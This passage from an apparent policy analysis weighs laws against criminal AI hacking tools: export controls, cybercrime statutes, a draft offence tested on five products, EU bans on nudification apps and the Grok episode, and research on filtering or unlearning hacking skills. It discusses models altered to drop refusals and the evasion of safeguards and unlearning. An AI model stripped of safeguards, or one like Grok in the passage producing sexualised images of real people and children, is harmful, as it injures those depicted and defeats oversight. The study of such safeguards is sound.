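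"Intrusion software" meant software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracted or changed data or made a program carry out instructions from outside. Exporters needed a licence for products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and for the technology for developing it. The controls didn't cover the intrusion software itself, apparently so that researchers could go on exchanging malware samples.

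But a lot of useful software behaves the same way. Automatic updaters may bypass security features to install programs without the user's help, and some experts wondered whether anti-virus software also met the definition, as Just Security reported. Researchers who find a flaw often write an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it, to prove the flaw is real. Explaining to a foreign colleague how the exploit works could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The control applied regardless of the exporter's intentions.

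The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015 and received what Learn Export Compliance calls a "deluge" of comments. In one scenario from the comments, a researcher discovers a flaw in a foreign company's product but can't immediately tell the company about it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed joint comments documenting how repressive governments had used surveillance exports to abuse human rights (EFF, 2015). EFF and its co-signers wanted the controls to work, but they warned that the proposal would affect important tools for security research and testing.

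The United States paused its implementation, although every other member had already adopted the controls, according to an opinion piece in The Hill. It then spent a year seeking changes that would let researchers share exploit code and let companies send penetration-testing code to their own offices abroad. Any change needed the agreement of all 41 members. At their meeting in December 2016, the members made minor wording changes and rejected the American requests, SecurityWeek reported.

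A year later the members also agreed to exempt technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to security incidents, and software that only installs updates with the owner's permission. They narrowed the control on operating software to "command and control". Bill Wright of the security company Symantec told CyberScoop that the changes dealt with "some of the most egregious impacts" but that the definition of intrusion software was still far too broad. The United States put a narrowed version into force in 2022, with a further exception for many cybersecurity exports.

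It took the members four years to add purpose to a definition written without it. Disclosing a flaw, responding to an incident and updating software with permission are all purposes, and a technical description of the code could not have distinguished them from an attack. A ban on "AI that writes working exploits" would have the same problem.

### Banning by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. The definition includes every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons. The "types and quantities" must also be consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

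Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's lists of chemicals, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but an army that fills a bomb with it still has a chemical weapon. The same would be true of a newly invented poison, so the treaty doesn't become outdated when chemists find new molecules.

The convention does have lists, called schedules, but they mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. A similar division makes sense for AI. A law could define a criminal tool by its purpose, while a regulator keeps a list of features that deserve attention, such as modules for negotiating ransoms, and updates it without going back to the legislature.

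The comparison is weaker when it comes to proof. An inspector who finds a thousand tonnes of an ingredient for nerve gas, and no lawful customer for it, doesn't need to know what the factory's director intended. Quantity means little for software, because one copy can serve any number of criminals. A court would have to rely on other signs, such as where the seller advertised, whether the seller checked who was buying, and whether the product has features that no honest security tester would want.

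### Which acts to punish

Other laws already punish the break-in itself, and none of these tool offences covers it. Article 6 covers producing, selling, importing or distributing a tool, making it available in other ways, procuring it for use, and possessing it. According to the commentary, making tools available can include compiling links that help people find them.

Countries may opt out of nearly all of the list, as long as they still criminalise supplying stolen passwords and other access codes. They may also make possession a crime only when a person holds a certain number of items. Britain's section 3A covers obtaining a tool for criminal use but not simply having one.

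A possession offence is particularly hard to apply to AI. It could catch the defenders who most need to study a criminal model, because they have to download it, and miss customers of an online service, who may possess only the model's answers. A law could leave possession out and still reach the people who supply many criminals at once.

Advertising is a more promising target. The American statute makes it a crime to advertise a device as a means of secret interception, even if its design is ordinary. A similar rule for AI tools would fill the gap that *Schweihs* left. A seller who renamed a general-purpose model and promoted it as a ransomware assistant would be guilty because of the promotion, and the prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the seller had changed the model. The rule could also catch fraudsters who sell criminals a product that doesn't work. Sellers would respond by advertising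 more carefully, but criminals would then have more trouble finding them.

### Intention, belief and reason to know

The wording on state of mind matters most for suppliers who don't care what their customers do. Article 6 requires what the commentary calls direct intent that somebody use the tool for a hacking offence. A seller can claim to have intended only to make money. Judges often infer intent from circumstances, and an advertisement on a criminal forum would be strong evidence, but a seller who says little is harder to convict.

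Under a second version of the offence in Section 3A, a person who supplies an article, or offers to, is guilty if he does so "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer crime. This version doesn't cover making a tool, so a programmer who writes a dangerous one and keeps it private is guilty only if he intended a crime.

"Likely" is hard to interpret because it could apply to each user or to all users together. Suppose that 10,000 people independently download a security tool and that each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it. The chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Supplying the tool is legal if courts consider each customer separately, but if they consider all customers together, supplying almost any popular dual-use program is a crime.

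The Berlin lecturer assumed that a few of his students used the programs to get into other people's computers, and he had heard of cases. Many German legal scholars think section 202c requires only conditional intent, meaning that the accused expects a possible crime and accepts it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht didn't have to decide whether the lecturer had accepted that possibility, because nmap was not a banned program. In Britain, where any program can be an "article", his guilt would have depended on the meaning of "likely".

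The American offence requires less proof. A person who sells a device is guilty if they do so "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it primarily useful for secret interception. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the seller expected any particular customer to bug anyone. "Reason to know" also covers a seller who carefully avoided finding out. Under a test of actual belief, by contrast, a company that asks its customers no questions may be better off than one that asks and gets a worrying answer.

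### Exceptions and penalties

Each of these laws protects legitimate work in some way. Article 6 excludes making or holding tools for "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Section 3A has no written exception for testers, who must rely on the fact that breaking into a system with its owner's permission is not unauthorised access. The American statute exempts communications companies and government bodies, along with their contractors, acting in the normal course of their work.

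The German ruling leaves professionals a lot of freedom. The manager of the penetration-testing company admitted that his staff used real malware from dubious internet forums. The judges accepted that these programs were probably criminal tools, but found that he was not preparing a crime, because his clients had agreed to the tests. It made no difference that other visitors to the forums probably had worse intentions.

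An exemption for approved organisations would be easier for a regulator to check than one based on purpose. But it would leave out students, hobbyists and volunteers who maintain free software, and they find many of the flaws that companies later repair. An exemption based on purpose includes them, but only a court can finally confirm that it applies. The possibility of an investigation may be enough to make people without a legal department stop looking for flaws. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the prosecutor to prove that the researcher lacked authorisation.

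Penalties for tool offences are usually modest. Section 202c allowed up to one year in prison when the German court considered it, compared with up to three years for the break-in. The maximum is two years in Britain and five under the American statute on bugging devices. The Budapest Convention requires penalties that include imprisonment but lets each country set the length.

Low maximum sentences make sense for someone who has prepared one crime and hasn't yet hurt anyone, but they fit less well when a single seller equips thousands of intruders. A drafter could set a higher maximum for commercial supply and let courts confiscate the earnings. The UN convention also allows heavier sentences when a crime affects critical infrastructure. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention requires countries to make companies liable when a manager's poor supervision allowed an employee to commit the offence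 for the company's benefit.

### One offence and five cases

A draft for AI could combine the Budapest definition of the tool with both of Britain's mental elements:

> It is an offence to make, adapt, advertise or make available, without right, an AI product designed or adapted primarily for committing computer crime or fraud, intending that someone use it for that purpose or believing that someone is likely to.

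"Without right" protects authorised testing, and "make available" includes selling access to a model that stays on the seller's server. The draft does not cover possession. The following table tests five products against each main element of the draft, and then against the whole sentence.

| Product | Designed or adapted primarily for crime? | Does the supplier intend crime? | Does the supplier believe crime is likely? | Is it an offence under the draft? |
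|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sold to fraudsters | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Penetration-testing agent | No | No | Depends on who can buy it | No |
| General coding model | No | No | Yes, for some users | No |
| Open-weight model altered to drop its refusals | Depends on the changes and how the uploader presents them | Hard to prove | Usually | Sometimes |
| Published test suite of software exploits | No | No | Possibly | No |

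The chatbot is the easy case because its seller has written instructions for producing scam messages and advertises to people who send them. If the seller claims to be indifferent to what customers do, "intending" may not be enough for a conviction, but "believing" is. The word "fraud" also matters because Article 6 of the convention applies only to tools for illegal access, interception and interference with data or systems. The convention deals with computer fraud separately in Article 8, so a chatbot that only writes convincing lies might not be a banned tool under Article 6.

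A penetration-testing agent finds its own way into a network and may do everything an intruder does, but its primary purpose is lawful because entering with the owner's permission isn't a crime. If "believing it likely" were the only test, the maker's liability would depend on its customers. A company that verifies that each buyer controls the network it wants to test has little reason to expect crime, while a company that sells to anyone who can pay has good reason to expect it. The draft makes neither company liable, so a legislator who wants customer checks would have to require them in a separate rule.

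The general coding model shows why belief can't be the only test. Its developer watches for abuse and closes accounts, so it knows that some users are criminals. If a pure belief test applied to the model as a whole, the developer would be guilty as soon as the product went on sale. Requiring either "intending" or "designed primarily for" would prevent this, but it would also protect a developer that knows about serious misuse and does very little to stop it. That failure is closer to negligence, and a tool offence is the wrong way to address it.

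Altered open-weight models are the hardest case. Someone downloads a model, trains it a little further or edits its weights so that it stops refusing requests, and uploads the result. Criminals want such models, but so do security testers, novelists and researchers who study safeguards. If the uploader has also trained the model on ransomware and promotes it on a criminal forum, the German test and the draft both cover it. If the uploader says only that the model answers everything, a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that its primary purpose is criminal.

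A belief test would catch many of these uploaders, since it is hard to release an unrestricted model to the whole world and sincerely expect no crime. But it would also catch people who supply such models to legitimate users, such as novelists. A legislature could instead ban the removal of safeguards, whatever the reason. That rule would target a trait of the model, which makes it much closer to a system ban, and it would make some safety research illegal unless the law exempted it. The draft's failure here is serious, because a quiet upload can help criminals as much as an openly criminal shop does.

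The test suite contains working exploits for known flaws and vulnerable copies of the programs, so that developers can measure how well a model hacks. Its authors publish it so that others can repeat the measurements. A criminal could copy an exploit and use it against someone who hasn't installed the patch, and the authors may well expect this. "Believing it likely" could therefore put them at legal risk, while the other elements would protect them. It is also doubtful that a collection of exploits is an "AI product", although it would certainly be an "article" under section 3A.

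The definition of the tool therefore decides four of the five cases, and the wording on the supplier's state of mind mainly helps against a seller who claims not to care how the tool is used. A broad definition with a strict requirement of intent would also protect most lawful suppliers, but researchers would find out only at trial whether a jury believed their account of what they intended.

### Whether AI needs an offence of its own

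Most of this draft repeats existing law. The existing offences cover programs, including those that contain a neural network, so they already apply to many criminal AI tools. A special offence would mainly be useful where the old wording fits badly, as it does for fraud and online services. Some countries, though, have other offences that cover tools for fraud. For online services, the Budapest commentary describes "making available" as placing devices online for others to use, which fits a hosted chatbot. It is less clear that a seller "supplies" a program under section 3A when customers only see its answers. If an answer consists of malware, that code is itself an article, but the prosecutor may then have to show what the seller knew about it. Legislators could cover both fraud and online services by adding a few words to existing statutes.

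US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI. The primer describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the most prominent state measures on AI security threats. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but neither makes it a crime to sell hacking tools. The primer also compares an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds with it. This comparison supports regulating the product built with a model, as tool offences do.

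Civil-liberties groups have mostly asked legislators to be specific. After the Hugging Face incident, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, urged them to focus on risks that actual incidents had demonstrated and on gaps in existing law. They argued that ordinary precautions, such as isolating the agents better and monitoring them more closely, could have prevented or limited the attack. They were writing about careless AI companies, but their advice is also a reasonable standard for a ban on criminal tools. The sponsors of such a ban should be able to name a seller whom prosecutors could not charge under current law.

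## What existing bans on AI applications have achieved

Several governments have banned particular AI applications. Their experience is some of the best evidence on how a ban on criminal hacking tools might fare, but there isn't much of it yet. The European Union (EU) began applying its first bans in February 2025, and its newest took effect on December 2, 2026.

### The EU's list of prohibited practices

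Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law in the world to draw such "red lines" for AI. Qualifiers or exceptions narrow nearly all of the original prohibitions, which Andrews summarises in *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect*.

| Prohibited practice | What narrows the prohibition |
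|---|---|
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | The technique must distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same harm test applies |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | The score must lead to unfair treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
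| Building face-recognition databases from online or security-camera images | The collection must be untargeted |
| Reading emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are exempt |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, politics or sexual orientation | Some sorting of lawfully collected data is exempt |
| Identifying people live in public places for the police | Police may do it to find certain victims, stop imminent threats or locate suspects in serious crimes |

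In many ordinary cases, whether a ban applies depends on its qualifiers. An employer may not use AI to read emotions in workers' faces, but a shop may use it on customers. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), emotion recognition outside work and education counts as high-risk, so the shop must tell its customers and meet further requirements. The law firm Cooley reports that lawmakers have since postponed those requirements to December 2027. Because the ban on crime prediction includes the word "solely", police may not rely on a personality profile alone, but they may use AI to support an assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

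The European Commission published guidelines with practical examples in February 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Violations of Article 5 carry the Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules for enforcing it applied only from August 2, 2026, eighteen months after the prohibitions took effect. In May 2026 member states were still choosing the authorities to enforce it. When the Commission asked governments whether the list of prohibitions needed changing, most saw no need, and they repeatedly noted that they had no practical experience with it.

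On July 31, 2026, the European Commission presented a new enforcement team. ABC News reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office in Brussels to monitor companies from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek. The Commission can interview a company's staff, fine the company or cut off its access to the EU market. It can also demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Employees and users can report violations through new confidential channels that the Commission has opened.

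As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. That could be a sign of success, because a ban that keeps a product off the market leaves nobody to fine. It could equally mean that few companies had wanted to sell social scoring in Europe, or that regulators were not looking for violations. Without an estimate of how common the banned practices would otherwise have been, Article 5 is weak evidence that application bans work.

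Only one member state suggested adding hacking tools to the list, meaning AI made to create or spread malware that might damage vital infrastructure, expose databases or put fundamental rights at risk. The Commission recommends a new prohibition only if the practice undermines EU values or rights in a way Article 5 doesn't cover and other EU law leaves a gap. It concluded that existing law, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risks of malware well enough, though it promised to keep watching. A special AI offence would face much the same objection anywhere that already has a working law against hacking tools.

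### Tools for making child abuse images

Britain's approach is much closer to what a ban on hacking tools would need. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering AI tools for generating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition of a tool included information in electronic form, so a file of model weights could qualify even without an app.

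Banning possession as well made sense here because almost nobody has a lawful reason to hold a model adapted to make abuse images, whereas security firms routinely hold hacking tools. The main exception is people who need to test whether an ordinary model can produce such images. In November 2025 the government proposed to let authorised developers and child-protection organisations run those tests.

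The offence depended on what someone had "made or adapted" the tool to do. A person who trains an open-weight image model further on abuse images has clearly adapted it to produce them, but the original developer has not made it for that purpose, even if determined users can get the same kind of image from it.

### American laws and lawsuits

In the United States, lawmakers have focused on sexual deepfakes and the people who publish them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish someone's intimate images without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. LawAI notes that nearly every state has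 its own law against sexual deepfakes.

Laws of this kind appeal to people who want to regulate applications and leave the technology alone. Ng praised the DEFIANCE Act in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*. The bill would impose civil penalties for making and distributing sexual deepfakes, and Ng liked that it applies whether someone uses an AI model or draws the picture in Microsoft Paint. Ng argued that the builder of a general-purpose model can't control what others do with it. But a law against publishing an image doesn't stop the app that made it from serving other customers.

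Some officials have therefore targeted "nudification" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites under existing law. His office later announced that ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California, and one operator agreed to pay $100,000. In 2025, Minnesota senators introduced a bill that would impose civil penalties of up to $500,000 on companies that let people in the state use nudification software. Meta sued a Hong Kong company the same year for continuing to advertise a nudification app on Meta's platforms after Meta had removed earlier ads.

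These cases shut down some sites, but the trade survived. According to Chiu's office, the 16 sites received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. In October 2026, the ten most popular sites received more than 38 million. These figures make it unlikely that two years of lawsuits shrank the trade much, but they don't show that it grew, because they cover different sites and may not use the same method.

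Closing a site may not remove it from search results. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported in June that the US Justice Department had seized several such sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, later searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, they found search results that still pointed to defunct sites, some of which had been seized. They recommended that search engines drop every result for a domain once authorities have seized it.

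### The Grok episode

At the start of 2026, lawmakers who had been thinking about specialised apps had to deal with a general-purpose product that did the same thing on a much larger scale.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to put her in a bikini or remove more of her clothes. Grok posted the altered picture under the original, where she and anyone else could see it. Some of the pictures showed children. Elon Musk's company xAI owned both Grok and X, so it controlled the model, the app and the place of publication.

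The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudes. It did not establish how many of the images were real people's photos altered without permission, so the number of victims is uncertain. The volume would still be large if the estimate were several times too high.

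On January 9, X restricted image generation in replies to paying subscribers, though people could still use Grok's separate app. The British government called the restriction insulting to victims because it turned an abusive function into a premium one. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. On January 12, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general began another on January 14.

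The same day, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also promised to block such requests elsewhere in Grok in places where the images were illegal. But in early February, Reuters journalists reported that Grok would still sexualise photos of them, even when told that the subjects had not agreed. The European Commission had opened its own investigation on January 26. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because nothing in Article 5 clearly covered what Grok had done.

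Lawmakers reacted almost as quickly as the regulators. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again in January. In Britain, Parliament had already approved an offence of creating intimate images of adults without consent. The government brought it into force and promised to use the Crime and Policing Bill to ban nudification tools.

The EU changed Article 5 itself. The package of AI Act amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 was mainly meant to simplify the law and postpone deadlines, and included no ban on nudification. The Council, which represents the member states, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added its own version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).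 The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement quoted Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the package through Parliament, describing the purpose of nudification apps as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people.

The episode weakens Ng's argument about general-purpose technology, because xAI ran Grok on its own servers and could change what it did for every user within days, as it eventually showed. Ng is right that someone who has released an open-weight model can't control its users. An application ban limited to specialised nudification apps would not have covered Grok, because undressing people was one of thousands of things it could do. The company acted under pressure from regulators with general powers over platforms and from two governments willing to switch the product off.

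### How the EU's nudification ban works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is meant to cover both specialised apps and general-purpose products. It prohibits providers from putting an AI system on the market if they intend it to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also applies to systems not intended for this if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

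The second test helps with general-purpose assistants, which a tool offence can't easily cover because a prosecutor would have to show that the maker designed the assistant for abuse. A regulator can instead show that the maker knew about the abuse and did too little. The regulation's examples of suitable measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards must reflect the state of the art and either prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider must also anticipate people who get around the safeguards without significant technical changes. Its duties after a reported failure depend partly on how it released the system, since it can't repair copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

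Users face a narrower test and break the rule only if they use AI for the purpose of making the forbidden images. Generating a nude by accident is not a violation, nor is using a badly protected image generator for ordinary pictures. The law remains an application ban because developers can still build the underlying capability to generate and alter images. It exempts authorities investigating crimes, and testers who check whether a system can produce child abuse material, where national law allows it.

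The ban on adult images is also narrow, applying only to realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity. It doesn't cover partial nudity, so Article 5 would still allow many of the Grok bikini pictures that caused the outcry in January, though other laws might not. A clear line at nudity is easier to apply than a ban on "degrading" pictures, and it probably made the law easier to pass. But it also lets providers allow pictures that fall just short of that line without breaking the ban.

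### The first days of the ban

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026, with no exemption for systems already on the market. That morning, Mantzarlis and a co-author found that people in Germany and Italy could still reach nine of the ten most visited nudification sites (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), the only one that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law.

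The investigators uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person to ten sites, and none rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress the figure without requiring payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The sites' protections seemed to consist mostly of checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent.

Using a picture of an invented person made the test ethically careful but legally inconclusive, because the ban protects identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggested that regulators would need either full access to how the sites process photos or a legal way to test them with real photos that people have donated. It may be simpler to check how the sites obtain consent. Under the regulation, a system intended for making intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box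 that the user ticks on someone else's behalf plainly doesn't meet that standard, and a regulator can see that without uploading a photo.

The first morning is too early to judge the law, though the sites' operators had known about it for months. They also had little reason to hurry, because several of the authorities that would pursue them were barely ready. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. Austria had not yet named a competent authority, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026).

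The division of work adds to the problem because the offenders that are hardest to find usually go to the offices with the least experience. Cooley explains that the AI Office in Brussels supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so this new central team handles products like Grok. A small nudification site that runs on another company's model usually falls to a national authority. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

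The Commission started with companies it could easily reach. On the ban's first day, it asked Google, Apple and Meta how nudification apps spread through their app stores, search results and social networks, and what they had done to prevent it, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, not the new ban. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until January 8, 2027, so providers must wait for its final advice on which safeguards are good enough.

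Other companies provide services that keep these businesses running. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study in which Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 web addresses in early 2026. They found 88 sites hosting sexual deepfakes, 38 of them dedicated to such images. Cloudflare was the host they identified most often, Google was the most common source of advertising and security certificates, and Proton was the most common email provider. Shultz and colleagues found that "gateway" pages also help, by putting a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. They identified 22 members of the European Parliament on such pages, and urged lawmakers to extend the ban to them even though the pages' owners supply no AI system themselves.

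### Why hacking is a harder case

If these bans have worked poorly, a ban on hacking tools will probably work even less well, because several features of sexual imagery make it easier to regulate.

Bans on AI-generated sexual images are helped most by the fact that anyone can recognise the output. With child abuse material, the picture is usually enough to establish that it is illegal, since no permission could make it lawful. Adult images are harder, because a nude made with consent may look exactly like one made without it. The EU therefore makes the seller collect proof of consent. A seller of hacking tools could similarly ask customers to prove that they control the network they want to test. But this would protect other people less than proof of consent to a picture does, because a customer with a working exploit can use it to break into any computer that runs the same flawed program,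 including those on other networks.

Lawmakers also had few legitimate uses to protect, such as virtual fitting rooms, medical simulations and images made with consent. Lawful uses are more common for election deepfakes, and US federal courts blocked laws against them in California and Hawaii because the laws might suppress parody and satire, according to LawAI. Hacking tools have an entire profession of lawful users, who pay for largely the same features that criminals want.

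Sellers of nudification apps have to be easy to find because many of their customers are ordinary people, some of them schoolchildren, who have seen an advertisement or typed a few words into a search engine. Removing an app from a store may be enough to make such people give up. A ransomware gang, by contrast, expects to earn money from its tools, so it will put up with invitation-only forums, awkward payments and a fair amount of searching. Even if the EU ban halves visits to nudification sites next year, that would be weak evidence that a similar ban would reduce hacking.

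Enforcement also depends on whether victims can tell that a banned product was used to harm them. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself knows what was done to her and often where the image appeared, and under the EU ban she can complain to an authority or go to court. A hospital whose files have been encrypted rarely knows whether the attacker used a criminal chatbot, an ordinary coding assistant or no AI at all, so regulators would hear about the break-in without learning whether the banned product was involved.

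In one respect, hacking is easier to defend against than fake nudes. A fake nude harms its subject as soon as other people see it, and nothing she does beforehand can make her photo impossible to misuse. An exploit works only if it reaches a computer whose owner hasn't yet repaired the flaw. A ban that only delays criminals by a few months could therefore prevent real damage, provided that defenders use the time to install the repairs.

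## Whether hacking ability can be removed from a general model

The EU's nudification ban covers general-purpose products by requiring their providers to have reasonable safeguards. A similar rule for hacking would work only if developers could remove a general-purpose model's ability to hack or control its use. They can try to remove the ability by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or suppressing the skill after training. If the ability remains, they can train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers, or limit who gets access.

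### Leaving material out of the training data

A model that has never read about a subject should know little about it. In the most thorough public test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the researchers worked at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

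Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. More than 91% passed. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, could then classify the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, about one document in twelve. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

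The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text about as long as a short word). They tested the models' knowledge with questions on weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, in which a model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

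The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. It withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training in absolute terms, though good material for it may be hard to get. They also tried teaching models false biology, and found no convincing evidence that this worked better than leaving the true material out.

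Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when they were given the relevant abstract with each question. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore be able to find the information that was removed from its training data.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues got a more modest result at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the filter removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Filtering caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But even the unfiltered model knew very little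 about these weapons, so the experiment is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a strong model.

The Anthropic team also had trouble defining what to remove. They compared six methods of recognising dangerous text, using artificial documents because they had no labelled real ones. The most accurate method needed a model too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When they used it only as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering too aggressively mainly damaged the model's grasp of ordinary chemistry and biology.

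Removing individual tokens from the training data, instead of entire documents, may do less damage to a model's other skills. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a test of this method that used medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other skills. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the filter meant that learning the unwanted subject took 7,000 times as much computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for the prospect of filtering a frontier model's data.

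Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies already filter their training data. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for an open-weight model. A regulator requiring filtering would need access to datasets that companies keep private for commercial reasons and because of copyright disputes.

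None of these experiments tested hacking, which would be harder to remove. A developer could filter out hacking tutorials, collections of exploits and posts from criminal forums. But ordinary programming text also contains a great deal about flaws, including bug reports that describe them and patches that show exactly where they were. Removing that material would take away much of what a model learns about repairing software. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, and hacking depends only partly on such facts. A filter also can't withhold a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. An agent looking for new flaws can read the target's code, much as the filtered models could read the abstracts.

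### Suppressing a skill after training

A developer can instead train a model on everything and later try to suppress the dangerous part of what it learned, which researchers call unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, adds small trained components that scramble the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material and leave that activity unchanged when the material is harmless.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, with similarly small effects on general knowledge. It also stopped a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, which filtering could not do. Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with one alone, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

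Suppression often leaves the knowledge in the model. Chen and colleagues chose filtering partly because existing unlearning methods can leave knowledge that can still be extracted, or damage useful skills. The 2026 work on tokens found filtering ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method when someone deliberately retrained the model.

While training Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model released in April 2026, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities more than its other skills, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. The finished model was worse at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced the week before and withheld from general release. On CyberGym, the test of finding real vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83%,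 according to Info-Tech Research Group.

We can't tell from these scores whether the experiment worked, because Opus 4.7 was a weaker model in general and would probably have scored lower anyway. To isolate the effect, someone would have to compare it with a version that Anthropic had trained the same way but without the reduction, and check that the two were equally good at ordinary programming. Even if the experiment caused the whole gap, a model that scores 73% can still hack.

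### Where hacking skill comes from

The main obstacle to removing hacking ability is that developers may never have deliberately added it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview got its hacking ability from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, not from training on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

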